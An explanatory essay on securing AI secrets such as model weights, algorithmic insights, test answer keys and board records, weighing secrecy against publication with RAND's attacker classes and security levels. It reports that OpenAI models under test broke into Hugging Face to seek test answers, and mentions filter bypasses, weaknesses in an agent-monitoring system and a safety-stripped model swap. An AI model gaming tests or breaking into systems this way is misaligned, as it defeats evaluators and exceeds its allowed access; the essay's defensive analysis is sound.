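# Protecting confidential AI information from states and criminals, and how secrecy itself creates cyber risk

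## What AI organisations keep secret and who tries to take it

AI companies, the institutes that test their systems and the public bodies that write rules for them all hold information they want to keep from outsiders. This includes material that cost more than a hundred million dollars to produce and frank remarks made in meetings. Foreign intelligence services and criminal gangs have reasons to want both, and sometimes rival firms and the organisation's own staff do too.

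Most of these secrets fall into four classes. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and a company's newest chatbot is essentially a file of them. Algorithmic insights are techniques or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as training settings that give the same performance for half the computing power. Evaluation data covers the questions, answer keys, scoring code and results of tests for models, such as an unpublished mathematics exam. Deliberation records are the minutes, recordings, messages and drafts from internal discussions, such as a meeting at which directors argued about delaying a release.

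### Where the secrets sit, and how much of one a thief needs

Weights sit on storage servers and in the memory of the machines that run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit US research organisation RAND, puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes. That estimate can be checked against models that anyone may download. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* (2026), which comes to 1.6 terabytes if each takes one byte. The same company's V4.1 Flash has 552 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, or a little over half a terabyte. Either would fit on a portable drive. Sending the larger one over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about three and a half hours, long enough for a defender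 who watches outgoing traffic to have a chance of noticing.

A thief needs essentially the whole file, since a model with half its weights missing does not work. A thief who has the whole file can use the model immediately, given the hardware to run it and knowledge of its architecture (the structure the weights fit into). RAND's researchers thought that an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. They estimated the computing cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Stolen weights keep their value roughly until an equally good model is free to download.

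RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), located algorithmic insights in source code, design documents, chat messages, slides and researchers' heads, often in several of these at once. An insight can be as large as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code or as small as a trick that one researcher explains to another in two sentences. Specialists at the study's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

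The study includes a made-up example of how ordinary a leak can be. A researcher asks a colleague how a training recipe depends on the choice of data. The colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. Anyone who breaks into one of those employees' accounts gets an insight worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs, and nobody can work out how many copies exist.

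An insight may stay valuable for weeks or years, depending on how soon rivals find it on their own or surpass it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that average rate, a technique that halves the computing power needed for training gives a lead of roughly eight months, if nobody else finds it sooner.

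The value of a stolen AI secret depends on what it is and who has it. Model weights give a thief one working model, whereas a better training method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Only someone with chips, data and engineers can use the method, but a thief without them may still sell it to someone who has them.

Evaluation data is small and often held by several parties. The people who wrote the questions have a copy, and the institute that runs the test, the developer whose model is tested and the platform that hosts the files may have one too. A few hundred questions with worked answers take up perhaps a few megabytes of text, which anyone can email. A leaked question spoils only that question, but a leaked answer key spoils the whole test, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. If nothing leaks,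 a test stays useful until models solve nearly all of it. By contrast, a test result, such as the finding that an unreleased model can carry out a certain kind of attack, can fit in one sentence and loses much of its sensitivity on the day the developer publishes it.

Deliberation records accumulate in email accounts, chat systems, shared drives and automatic meeting transcripts. A year of them may run to many gigabytes, but a thief seldom needs more than a paragraph. How long they stay sensitive is harder to predict than for other kinds of confidential information. A negotiator's fallback position loses its value once the parties sign, while a candid admission about a product's risks may matter in court years later.

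### Why stealing a copy is different

Security specialists distinguish three properties of information that an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the information, integrity means nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means its owner can get it when they need it.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had an availability problem in January 2025, when waves of junk traffic hit its services and it stopped taking new registrations (SC Media, *New DeepSeek jailbreak discovered as attacks analyzed*). The hosting company Prime Intellect had an integrity problem in November 2026. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an intruder replaced a model on its service with a copy stripped of its safety refusals, and that the copy's scores on two capability tests did not reveal the swap. The intruder's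 copy was a modified version of publicly available weights, so the swap itself required no secret information.

The copying of a confidential file is harder to notice than the theft of a laptop, because the original file stays in place and the owner can keep using it. The owner also cannot make the information secret again, because a thief who returns one copy can keep another.

An organisation may discover a theft late or never. RAND's researchers wrote that most advanced persistent threats, in which skilled intruders settle into a network and stay there, go on for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national-security specialists they consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. An organisation with no known thefts therefore has only weak evidence that nobody has taken anything.

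Criminals can also use a victim's model without permission instead of copying it, a practice known as LLM-jacking, after "large language model". Victims may notice this kind of theft on their bills. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, described an AI agent that attackers had built to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, in *FT* (2026), relayed Financial Times reporting that sellers on underground markets resell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%.

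### How capable the attackers are

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It pairs each class with a level of protection meant to stop attacks of that class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some professional security skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
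| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Lone professionals; skilled groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

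The classes describe operations, so one attacker can appear in several of them. RAND's researchers estimated that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so an AI company could face one without being a national priority. States reserve OC5 operations for the few targets they want most. Such an effort draws on far more than hackers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* lists saboteurs, surveillance and logistics specialists, human agents, and social engineers, who trick people into giving access.

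Insiders are classed as OC3, alongside criminal syndicates, even though a disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars to spend. An insider's access makes up for the smaller budget, and RAND's researchers judged that a robust defence against insiders takes about as much investment as one against a syndicate.

I would not be reassured by the ceilings.

RAND's figures cover the cost of one operation, and a state that has spent decades building tools and listening posts pays little extra to use them again. The figures also date from 2024 and count human labour. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, so ten people can probably do more now than RAND's table implies. Many thefts also need little capacity. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues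 consulted thought that even an OC1 attacker could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or a former employee.

### What they want

Ransomware groups are criminals who lock a victim's data, threaten to publish it, or both, and demand payment. They need not be interested in AI. They care about how much the victim would pay, so a folder of embarrassing meeting minutes may be worth as much to them as a breakthrough in training.

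Many ransomware groups work as a kind of franchise, called ransomware-as-a-service. The operators write the software that locks victims' files, run the website where stolen files appear, and usually provide a channel for victims to bargain and pay. An affiliate picks a target, breaks into its network, copies whatever looks valuable and sets off the software. The two sides then split any ransom, and the affiliate commonly gets the larger share. Instead of breaking in themselves, some affiliates buy a working login from an access broker, who specialises in finding and selling ways into networks.

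This division of labour lowers the skill an attack requires. A lone hacker who would otherwise belong in OC2 can rent some of the equipment of an OC3 syndicate. It also means that after a theft both the affiliate and the operator may hold a copy, and the two can fall out.

States want AI capabilities or advance knowledge of others' plans. Stolen weights would give them a working model at once, while insights could help a country that is short of advanced chips get more from those it has. Advance knowledge comes mostly from records of deliberations, which can reveal which model a company will release next, what a regulator plans to propose, or how much a delegation will concede. States also steal for more mundane reasons. Google's chief threat analyst said a Chinese espionage group was behind one of the server hijackings that LB.ua described.

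Competitors mainly want methods, which they can build into their own products with less risk of being caught than if they ran a stolen model. An obvious way to get them is to hire the victim's employees, or to pay them while they still work there. In March 2024, the US Department of Justice charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese AI companies.

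Some insiders sell information, some leak it because of a grudge, and others believe the public ought to know. Many disclose it unintentionally, by talking too much or falling for a trick. Outsiders can also bribe, blackmail or seduce insiders. Participants in the RAND workshop consistently ranked this human side of espionage as their highest-priority threat. The motive may remain unclear even after an arrest. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, US prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room, but the authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved.

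The table below pairs the four classes of secret with these attackers. "Charged" means that prosecutors have brought a case. "Feared" means that none of the incidents mentioned in this discussion is an example, though others may well exist. RAND's list of serious breaches includes source-code break-ins at Google and Microsoft. Source code can contain insights, but neither break-in is publicly known as a theft of AI methods. The table lists no human thief for evaluation data because the intruders that went after test answers in July 2026 were OpenAI's own models under test, as ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* recounts.

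| | Ransomware and extortion groups | States | Competitors | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Feared | Feared | Feared | Documented: RAND counts one leak, arguably two, apparently by people with permitted access |
| Algorithmic insights | Source code only: Microsoft | Source code only: Google, suspected | Charged: Google engineer with ties to Chinese firms | Charged: the same engineer, per the US Department of Justice |
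| Evaluation data | Feared | Feared | Feared | Feared |
| Deliberation records | Feared | Feared | Feared | Charged: OpenAI engineer, per National Herald |

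## Deciding what to keep secret, and how secrecy creates risk

Keeping information confidential can itself create a cyber risk, because secrecy can make the information valuable to attackers. They can use it, sell it, or demand money from its owner not to reveal it. If the organisation published the same information, nobody would pay for it or break in to get it.

Some information is worth stealing only because it is secret, while other information is dangerous even when it is public. The answer key to a test is worth stealing only while few people have it, because once it is public everyone knows that high scores mean nothing. A recipe for a nerve agent works just as well after it is published. Most AI secrets are a mixture of the two. Publishing a model's weights would end the commercial lead they give their owner, but the model could still do everything it could do before, including anything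 harmful.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that true information will spread and cause harm, or help someone to cause it. He listed such harms without trying to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, but anyone deciding what to do with a particular document has to weigh them. Keeping the document secret reduces the harm of disclosure from a certainty to a risk, but that risk recurs every year, and protecting the document costs money for as long as it stays secret.

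Suppose that publishing a candid internal review would cost a company $1 million in lost business. If the company keeps the review secret, there is a 5% chance each year of a theft that would cost $4 million. Theft would cost more than publication because the thief would pick the worst moment and the concealment would become part of the scandal. The expected loss from theft is $200,000 a year, and protecting the review costs another $100,000 a year. Secrecy is therefore cheaper than publication for about three years, and more expensive after that. If nobody needs the review after one year, destroying it then would be cheaper still. These figures are invented, but the length of time a secret has to last matters a great deal whatever the figures are.

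### Extortion needs a secret

As Bostrom put it, blackmail works only if the target believes that the blackmailer has something damaging to release. So nobody can blackmail a company by threatening to reveal a security incident that it has already described in public.

However, a company that publishes its secrets to escape blackmail causes the harm the blackmailer threatened, which makes sense only if the company alone bears that harm and can withstand it. In 2015 thieves stole customer records from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The security technologist Schneier (2016), in *Data Is a Toxic Asset, So Why Not Throw It Out?*, counted this among the year's thefts for embarrassment or coercion. Publishing the customer list first would have made no sense, because the customers would have borne the harm. Schneier's remedy was for the site to process the card payment,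 let the customer in, and then delete everything that identified them.

Publishing files also removes only the threat to leak them. Ransomware groups can still lock the files, although the organisation can often get a copy of a published file back from a reader. The risk of ransom is therefore a stronger reason to hold less information than to publish it.

### The thief knows and the public does not

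During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake the towns of Mequinenza and Lérida. Kerckhoffs tells the story in *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 essay on military ciphers that security specialists still cite. The theft was useful because the French presumably kept trusting the cipher. Kerckhoffs also describes a Citizen Dlandol, who in 1793 printed the keys to several royalist ciphers to make them worthless. Suchet would have been better off if the thief had published his cipher too, because he would have known to stop using it.

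Something similar could happen with an unreleased AI model. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the models behind the major AI products spend months inside the company before release, during which adversaries badly want to steal them and the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see their dangers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems to run first inside the companies that build them. A state that stole such a model could use it to hack hospitals and banks that did not know it existed.

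A company can warn people about a model's abilities without giving them access to the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, and reported a large jump in its cyber abilities, before releasing it. A bank can't run a model from a description of it, but it can respond to the warning by making security repairs sooner.

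Warnings also carry risk. Bostrom used the term "attention hazard" for the risk that merely pointing at a promising line of attack saves attackers the work of finding it. The security trade-press article *Disclosure Helps Bad Guys -- But Not The Way You'd Think*, from Dark Reading, described how a new attack on websites spreads. At first only a few skilled people can profit from it. Then someone releases a script that anyone can run, so total damage rises while the first users' profits fall. Publishing at the wrong moment can therefore replace a few expert attackers with thousands of amateurs.

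In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Swire (2004) proposed sorting such cases by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. This gives four combinations. The table uses Swire's names for them and adds AI examples.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a training trick that is already in textbooks | Open source: a general method for monitoring AI agents |
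| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: worked answers to questions about making a pathogen | Information sharing: a flaw in software that many AI companies run |

Cases in the bottom right-hand corner are the hardest, and security researchers have a standard practice for them called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The delay protects users while they have no defence, and publication lets everyone affected learn about the flaw and other designers learn what to avoid.

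Withholding details may delay attackers less than a defender wants, because they may need little information. In an exchange on the blog of the security specialist Shostack (2004), Swire discussed the possibility that a rough hint is enough for a hacker, who can keep trying until something works. Swire accepted that, to the extent that this is true, there is less reason to withhold the details.

### One large store

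According to OpenAI's account, reported by The Irish Times, the OpenAI models that were seeking test answers in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, because they had inferred that it could hold clues to passing the test.

Human thieves can reason in the same way. Schneier cites breaches at the health insurer Anthem and the retailer Target, which affected 80 million and 110 million people respectively. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may also infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British spy, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

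Splitting secrets across several stores does not by itself reduce the expected loss. Suppose an organisation has secrets worth $10 million and thieves have a 2% chance each year of getting into any one store. With everything in one store, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. With ten stores of $1 million each, there are ten chances of losing a tenth as much, so the expected loss is still $200,000. Splitting raises the chance of losing something from 2% to about 18%, but almost eliminates the chance of losing everything.

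The case against a single store therefore depends on whether the 2% risk stays at 2%. A bigger prize raises the risk, because a $10 million haul would repay an operation that cost $1 million, RAND's ceiling for OC3, and a $1 million haul would not. But one store is also cheaper to guard well than ten, which lowers the risk. For a company with a good security team and a small budget, one well-guarded store may be the better choice. Unlike splitting information across stores, keeping ten complete copies of a weights file gives a thief ten chances to steal all of it.

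Schneier proposed addressing the problem of large data stores by storing less data, a practice known as data minimisation. He called stored personal data a toxic asset because many people want it, companies struggle to secure it, and a leak does lasting damage. In 2015, thieves took records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles government employees' files. Some of the records were decades old, and the office could have moved the older ones offline or onto a separate network.

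Schneier acknowledged that deleting data has drawbacks. Without stored card numbers, Ashley Madison could not have charged a monthly fee, and customers who forgot their passwords would have had more trouble getting back in. Government researchers would have had to wait for old files. Mondaq's *Is Data Really a Toxic Asset?*, written by lawyers, calls the "toxic asset" label alarmist. The label does fit model weights badly, because they keep earning money, but it fits the old chat logs, abandoned drafts and forgotten copies that pile up because storage is cheap. Schneier, quoted in Professional Security, says there are now so many of these because people put into e-mails and text messages what they once said aloud, and the words stay on file. However, deleting old access logs may leave an organisation unable to work out what a thief took.

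### Each holder is another way out

A secret with more holders has more ways to escape. If each of *n* holders has the same chance *p* of leaking it in a year, and the leaks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that every holder keeps the secret is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A holder may be a person, a supplier or a server with a copy.

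| Chance that one holder leaks in a year | 1 holder | 10 holders | 100 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

The 1% row uses an illustrative rate, not a measured one. The risk of a leak grows with time as it does with the number of holders. If ten holders each have a 1% chance of leaking the secret in a year, the chance of a leak over five years is about 40%. When the total risk is small, making each holder a tenth as likely to leak reduces it about as much as having a tenth as many holders.

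The risks of a leak from each person who holds a secret are often not independent. Ten people may keep their copies on the same e-mail server, so one break-in exposes all ten. Suppose the server has a 5% chance of a breach each year and each person separately has a 1% chance of leaking the secret. The total chance of a leak is then about 14% a year. Taking the secret away from nine of the ten people lowers it only to about 6%, because the last copy is still on the server. Reducing the risk much further would require moving that copy somewhere safer.

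The formula also assumes that all holders are equally likely to leak and that leaks are accidental. In practice, an attacker looks for the weakest holder and tries the next if that attempt fails. A single contractor with a 10% chance of leaking is a greater danger than nine employees with a 0.1% chance each, whose combined chance is less than 1%. Holders can also affect one another, because people tend to take less care with something that a hundred colleagues already know. Adding names to a list may therefore raise *p* for everyone on it.

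These are reasons to share secrets with fewer people, not to publish them. But researchers who cannot see each other's work will repeat each other's mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still make compartmentalisation, which means giving people only what their work needs, the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights. At their highest security levels, it includes restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

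Kerckhoffs was also thinking about the people who hold a secret when he wrote his best-known rule. He argued that if a cipher system has to stay secret and too many officers carry it, any engagement in which one of them takes part could compromise it, even if none of them is a traitor. So he required that the system, meaning its tables, codebooks and machines, should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The key would stay secret, and his next rule was that officers must be able to remember it without notes and change it whenever they liked. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget the part about changing the key.

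For AI secrets, the more important requirement of a Kerckhoffs key may be that its owner can replace it after a theft. A password is a good key because the old one stops working once it is replaced. Test questions are a poor one because somebody has to write new ones. Weights and algorithmic insights cannot serve as keys at all. Even if a company trains another model, the thief's copy of the old one will run just as well. The company can instead encrypt the weights, keep the encryption keys few and replaceable, and design the storage system on the assumption that the thief knows how it works.

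### Faults that outsiders cannot see

Hiding how a system works slows attackers down. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) acknowledge this in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, but also explain why security specialists distrust the practice. An organisation that relies on concealment as its main protection may believe it is safe when it is not. Flaws exist even if nobody has published them, and the outsiders who would have found them never get to look.

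How long concealment works depends on how often an attacker can try. Swire observed that a hidden defence works best against a first attack, like a concealed pit that only the first attacker falls into. Many computer systems let attackers try repeatedly with little effort or risk, and learn a little each time. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire, summarised him as saying that secrecy makes more sense where probing is impossible, difficult or pointless. Attackers can easily probe a chatbot's filter against dangerous requests, because anyone with an account can send it thousands of variations. Probing a closely watched weights store is harder, because each failed attempt may give the intruder away.

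Outside reviewers do find weaknesses in AI companies' safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unpublished versions of their filters. The testers found ways round the filters, and the companies used those findings to strengthen their safeguards.

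All these reviewers had private access, and neither company had to publish its defences, so the evidence supports giving access to selected outsiders, which is a smaller step than openness. Each reviewer is another person who could expose the secret. If each holder has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, adding five reviewers to ten existing holders raises the yearly risk from about 10% to 14%. That increase is worth accepting if one of the reviewers finds a fault that would have exposed the whole system. Charnock and colleagues also mention that developers might stop looking closely at their own practices if they had to publish whatever they discovered.

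A different weakness of private reports is that readers may be unable to check them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models. They point to a METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models. Scientific claims raise the same difficulty. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading AI conference, argues that safety claims about the most advanced models often reverse the usual expectation in machine learning that more consequential claims come with more disclosure. The paper calls this an "evidential inversion".

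It is uncertain how much safety research AI companies keep to themselves. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* cites multiple accounts that leading developers keep some of it internal, but its author is much less sure why and allows that the reasons may be innocent. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates two motives for secrecy that are easy to confuse, keeping attackers out and staying ahead of rivals. Both may be legitimate, but a company that withholds a safety result because of its competitors should not claim that it did so for security.

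Insiders also have personal reasons to like secrecy. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that in a culture of secrecy, access to deeper secrets brings higher status. Critics of secrecy have interests too. After the July break-in, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is sharing AI models, said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

### What confidentiality protects

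Kerckhoffs accepted the need for some secrets. He cited a historian's account of 1814, when Napoleon wanted his distant garrisons to rejoin the main army. The use of ciphers had lapsed, so his staff sent the orders in plain French, and the enemy captured most of the orders. If an army published its movements, nobody could demand a ransom to keep them secret, but the enemy could use them to win the war.

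Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own machines can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair a safeguard that fails. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, as somebody had done with the copy of DeepSeek that an intruder planted at Prime Intellect. But *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness at Columbia University, argues that open models let the people who build on them control every layer of their safety tools and avoid surprises when a supplier updates a model. It describes the dispute as a continuation of the decades-old debate about publishing security tools that attackers can also use. These benefits are persuasive for a model whose dangerous abilities are slight or already widely available. If a model can do serious harm that no public model can, the benefits would have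 to outweigh the danger of giving everyone permanent access to it.

Tests for dangerous AI abilities can contain dangerous information. A question that checks whether a model can help someone make a pathogen needs a correct answer for scoring, and that answer may be exactly what an attacker lacks. Even the choice of topics can show which routes experts consider promising. Publishing such a test destroys its value as a test, but that loss is minor compared with the lasting harm the information could do.

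People also speak more freely in private. Bostrom cites a 2008 study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began publishing detailed transcripts of its monetary policy meetings. The debate also seemed to get worse. The study covers one committee in one country, but a similar effect is plausible on an AI company's board, where a director's doubts about a release could later appear in a lawsuit. A director who expects a thief to get the transcript has the same reason to keep quiet as one who expects the company to publish it, so a board that wants frank discussion has to protect its transcripts from theft as well as mark them "confidential".

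### One state or everyone

Publishing a secret gives it to hostile states along with everyone else. Some people would still prefer that to one hostile state alone having it. Publication can be the lesser harm only if the benefits of everyone knowing outweigh the harm that the other new holders might do. Publication would let defenders prepare and remove the hostile state's advantage over rivals that lacked the secret, and these benefits could be large enough.

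Bostrom called information an enemy hazard when it makes a particular adversary stronger, and a development hazard when new knowledge creates dangers regardless of who holds it. If one state steals confidential AI information, the risk is mainly an enemy hazard. Releasing the information to everyone reduces that state's relative gain but may create a development hazard.

Theft of a negotiating position is worse than its public release, because a delegation that doesn't know its opponents have read its fallback plan will keep bargaining with it. If the plan had appeared in the newspapers, the delegation would know it needed a new one. Publicly releasing details of a software flaw is worse than theft before a fix exists, but usually better afterwards, since users who haven't heard about the flaw may not install the fix. Releasing a model with unusual destructive abilities is generally worse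 than having it stolen, because release gives the model to every criminal group and every other state as well as the thief.

A defender can get the benefits of wider knowledge without releasing such a model to everyone. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a small group of organisations so that they could defend against cyberattacks. That let some defenders prepare, but it also gave each of them access that could be stolen.

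Algorithmic insights are harder to judge, partly because publishing them changes how hard developers race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a country in which every AI company publishes its capability findings at once. Each finding then moves all the companies forward together, so none can get ahead through research, and each has to account for all the danger its research adds. In an example with three companies, removing only the competition between them leaves research at 0.33%, while complete publication can lower it to 0.06%, the level they would choose if they coordinated.

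The result depends on complete and immediate publication. A company that keeps some research private again has a reason to speed up. Publishing only within one country requires keeping the findings from foreigners, which looks fragile as a safeguard. If even a thousand people at the companies could read the findings, the holder formula with *p* at 1% would make a leak within a year practically certain.

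Bostrom also raised the possibility that secrets may leak faster as a country's lead grows, so that nobody can keep more than about one generation of technology hidden from a rival. Inventing the next generation sooner would then give both sides more destructive weapons sooner without lengthening the lead. He was writing about military research, and it is unknown whether AI secrets leak this way. If they do, a developer should ask before starting a project whether it could keep the result secret.

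### Publish, never record, delete early, or keep and defend

RAND's framework for algorithmic insights describes what protection an insight would need but leaves the organisation to decide which insights deserve protection. The arguments above suggest four questions for making that decision about any kind of secret. They are best asked before the document containing the secret exists.

1. **If this appeared in public tomorrow, who could do serious harm that they cannot do today?** If the answer is nobody, and the owner can bear the embarrassment, publish. If the danger would end with a repair or an announcement, set a date for publication now.
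2. **Does anyone need a record of it?** If a conversation would do and no law requires a record, do not make one.
3. **When will the last person stop needing it?** Set a date for deletion, and include backups and the copies that other people hold.
4. **Who would want it in the meantime, and who has to hold it?** Keep what is left, limit the holders, and defend it against the attackers most likely to come.

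Most items need splitting first, because a single file often contains parts that belong in different categories. The four examples below show how.

Suppose a developer discovers that its monitoring system misses a certain kind of sabotage by AI agents. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves and are generally safe to describe, from specific safeguards, whose details could help someone evade them. The developer should publish the general finding immediately, because other companies' monitoring may miss the same sabotage. It should share the exact method of evasion privately with those who can fix the flaw, then publish that too after a fixed period, because a delay with no end date can easily become permanent. It should keep the experimental logs until outside reviewers have checked the result, then delete any that contain private material.

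A set of hazardous test questions should not be published, but much of the dangerous detail can still be removed from it. If a scorer needs only to recognise the right answer, nobody has to write out a full working procedure, and a less dangerous question that tests the same skill may be enough. The institute that runs the test can publish its general method and the overall scores, after checking that neither reveals a promising line of attack. Each outside party should delete its copy when its part of the work ends, while the institute keeps and defends the master copy for as long as the test is in use. The owner of an ordinary mathematics test, by contrast, can publish it once it is no longer useful.

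A board needs a record of what it decided and why, but usually doesn't need a full transcript. It should turn off recording and automatic transcription, write short minutes, and publish any decision that affects public safety. If a secretary needs a recording to write the minutes, the company can delete it once the board has approved them. The law may require a company to keep certain records, and it must not destroy anything relevant to a lawsuit or an investigation, so its lawyers have to set the deletion dates. Without a transcript, outsiders who later ask whether the directors knew about a danger will have less evidence, so the minutes should record serious objections and the reasons for overruling them.

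A company must first decide whether a model's weights are safe to publish, because publication cannot be reversed. If they are not, the company still needs the weights to have a model, but it can reduce the number of copies it has to protect. Training leaves behind intermediate versions of the model, and researchers make copies for experiments. Many of these are nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished file, yet nobody at the company may be using them. The company should delete them and defend the few copies that remain. It can still publish what the model can do, so that other people have time to prepare in case the weights are stolen.

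## Choosing how strong the protection must be

The protection an asset needs depends on who might attack it. Defenses that stop a hobbyist will not stop an intelligence service. A usable security goal therefore names the asset, the strongest attacker the defenses must withstand, and how long they must last.

The answer key to an ordinary mathematics test might tempt a lone hacker, but no state would spend a year trying to steal it. Until the institute that holds the key retires the test, it can aim to stop OC2 operations, in which one capable person works for several weeks. A company whose board minutes would embarrass it if leaked should expect an attack by a ransomware group, which is an OC3 operation. The weights of a model that could help someone attack a power grid may need protection against OC4 or OC5 operations until equally capable models are free to download.

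Protection also has to meet the target everywhere people use the asset, because a thief will pick the weakest place. For weights, RAND considered five settings: training, research, use inside the company, service to the public over the internet, and copies running on another organisation's premises.

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each list measures for a class of attacker. RAND's researchers left it to companies and policymakers to decide which level a particular model needs. They wrote the levels for model weights, and algorithmic insights now have their own scale, ISL1 to ISL5. Anyone protecting evaluation data or meeting minutes can use the attacker classes from SL1 to SL5 but has to adapt the measures.

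Two assumptions behind the levels could mislead a defender. First, each level should "likely" stop a single operation, but a company may face several. If its defences stop nine in ten OC3 operations and five gangs try in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. Second, the levels assume that an attacking state is foreign and working in secret. RAND's researchers warned that a company would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government might break in.

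### How RAND arrived at the levels

RAND's researchers first collected possible ways to steal weights from published work and interviews with 32 experts. They kept an attack if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real system, if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely.

This produced 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. Seven involve physical access, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Others go through suppliers, or through people whom an attacker bribes, threatens or plants in a job. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

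The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score represented the chance that one operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if stealing them required other attacks. The researchers combined the scores into a rough average, showed it to the experts, and held workshops for them to debate it. The researchers disregarded any claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker known to have carried it out.

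These scores largely determined which defences went into which level. Suppose the experts gave an attack a score of 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4. The defence against it would first be required at SL4, the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks are of this kind, out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. A company that prepared for a state by strengthening its defences against criminals could remain vulnerable to all eight.

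Expert judgement of this kind can show that an attack is possible, because one documented case is enough, but it is much weaker evidence that a set of measures would work. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A compromise between these opinions does not measure how well the protections would work.

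Eighteen of the 32 experts worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and six were government security specialists. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks, so the scores for OC5, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret, may rest on very few people's judgments. RAND cautioned that its assessment could well understate the threat, since it can't include attacks that only the attackers know about.

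The experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each level than about which ones contributed most to security. A company with a small budget therefore has little basis for keeping only the most important measures in a level and dropping the rest.

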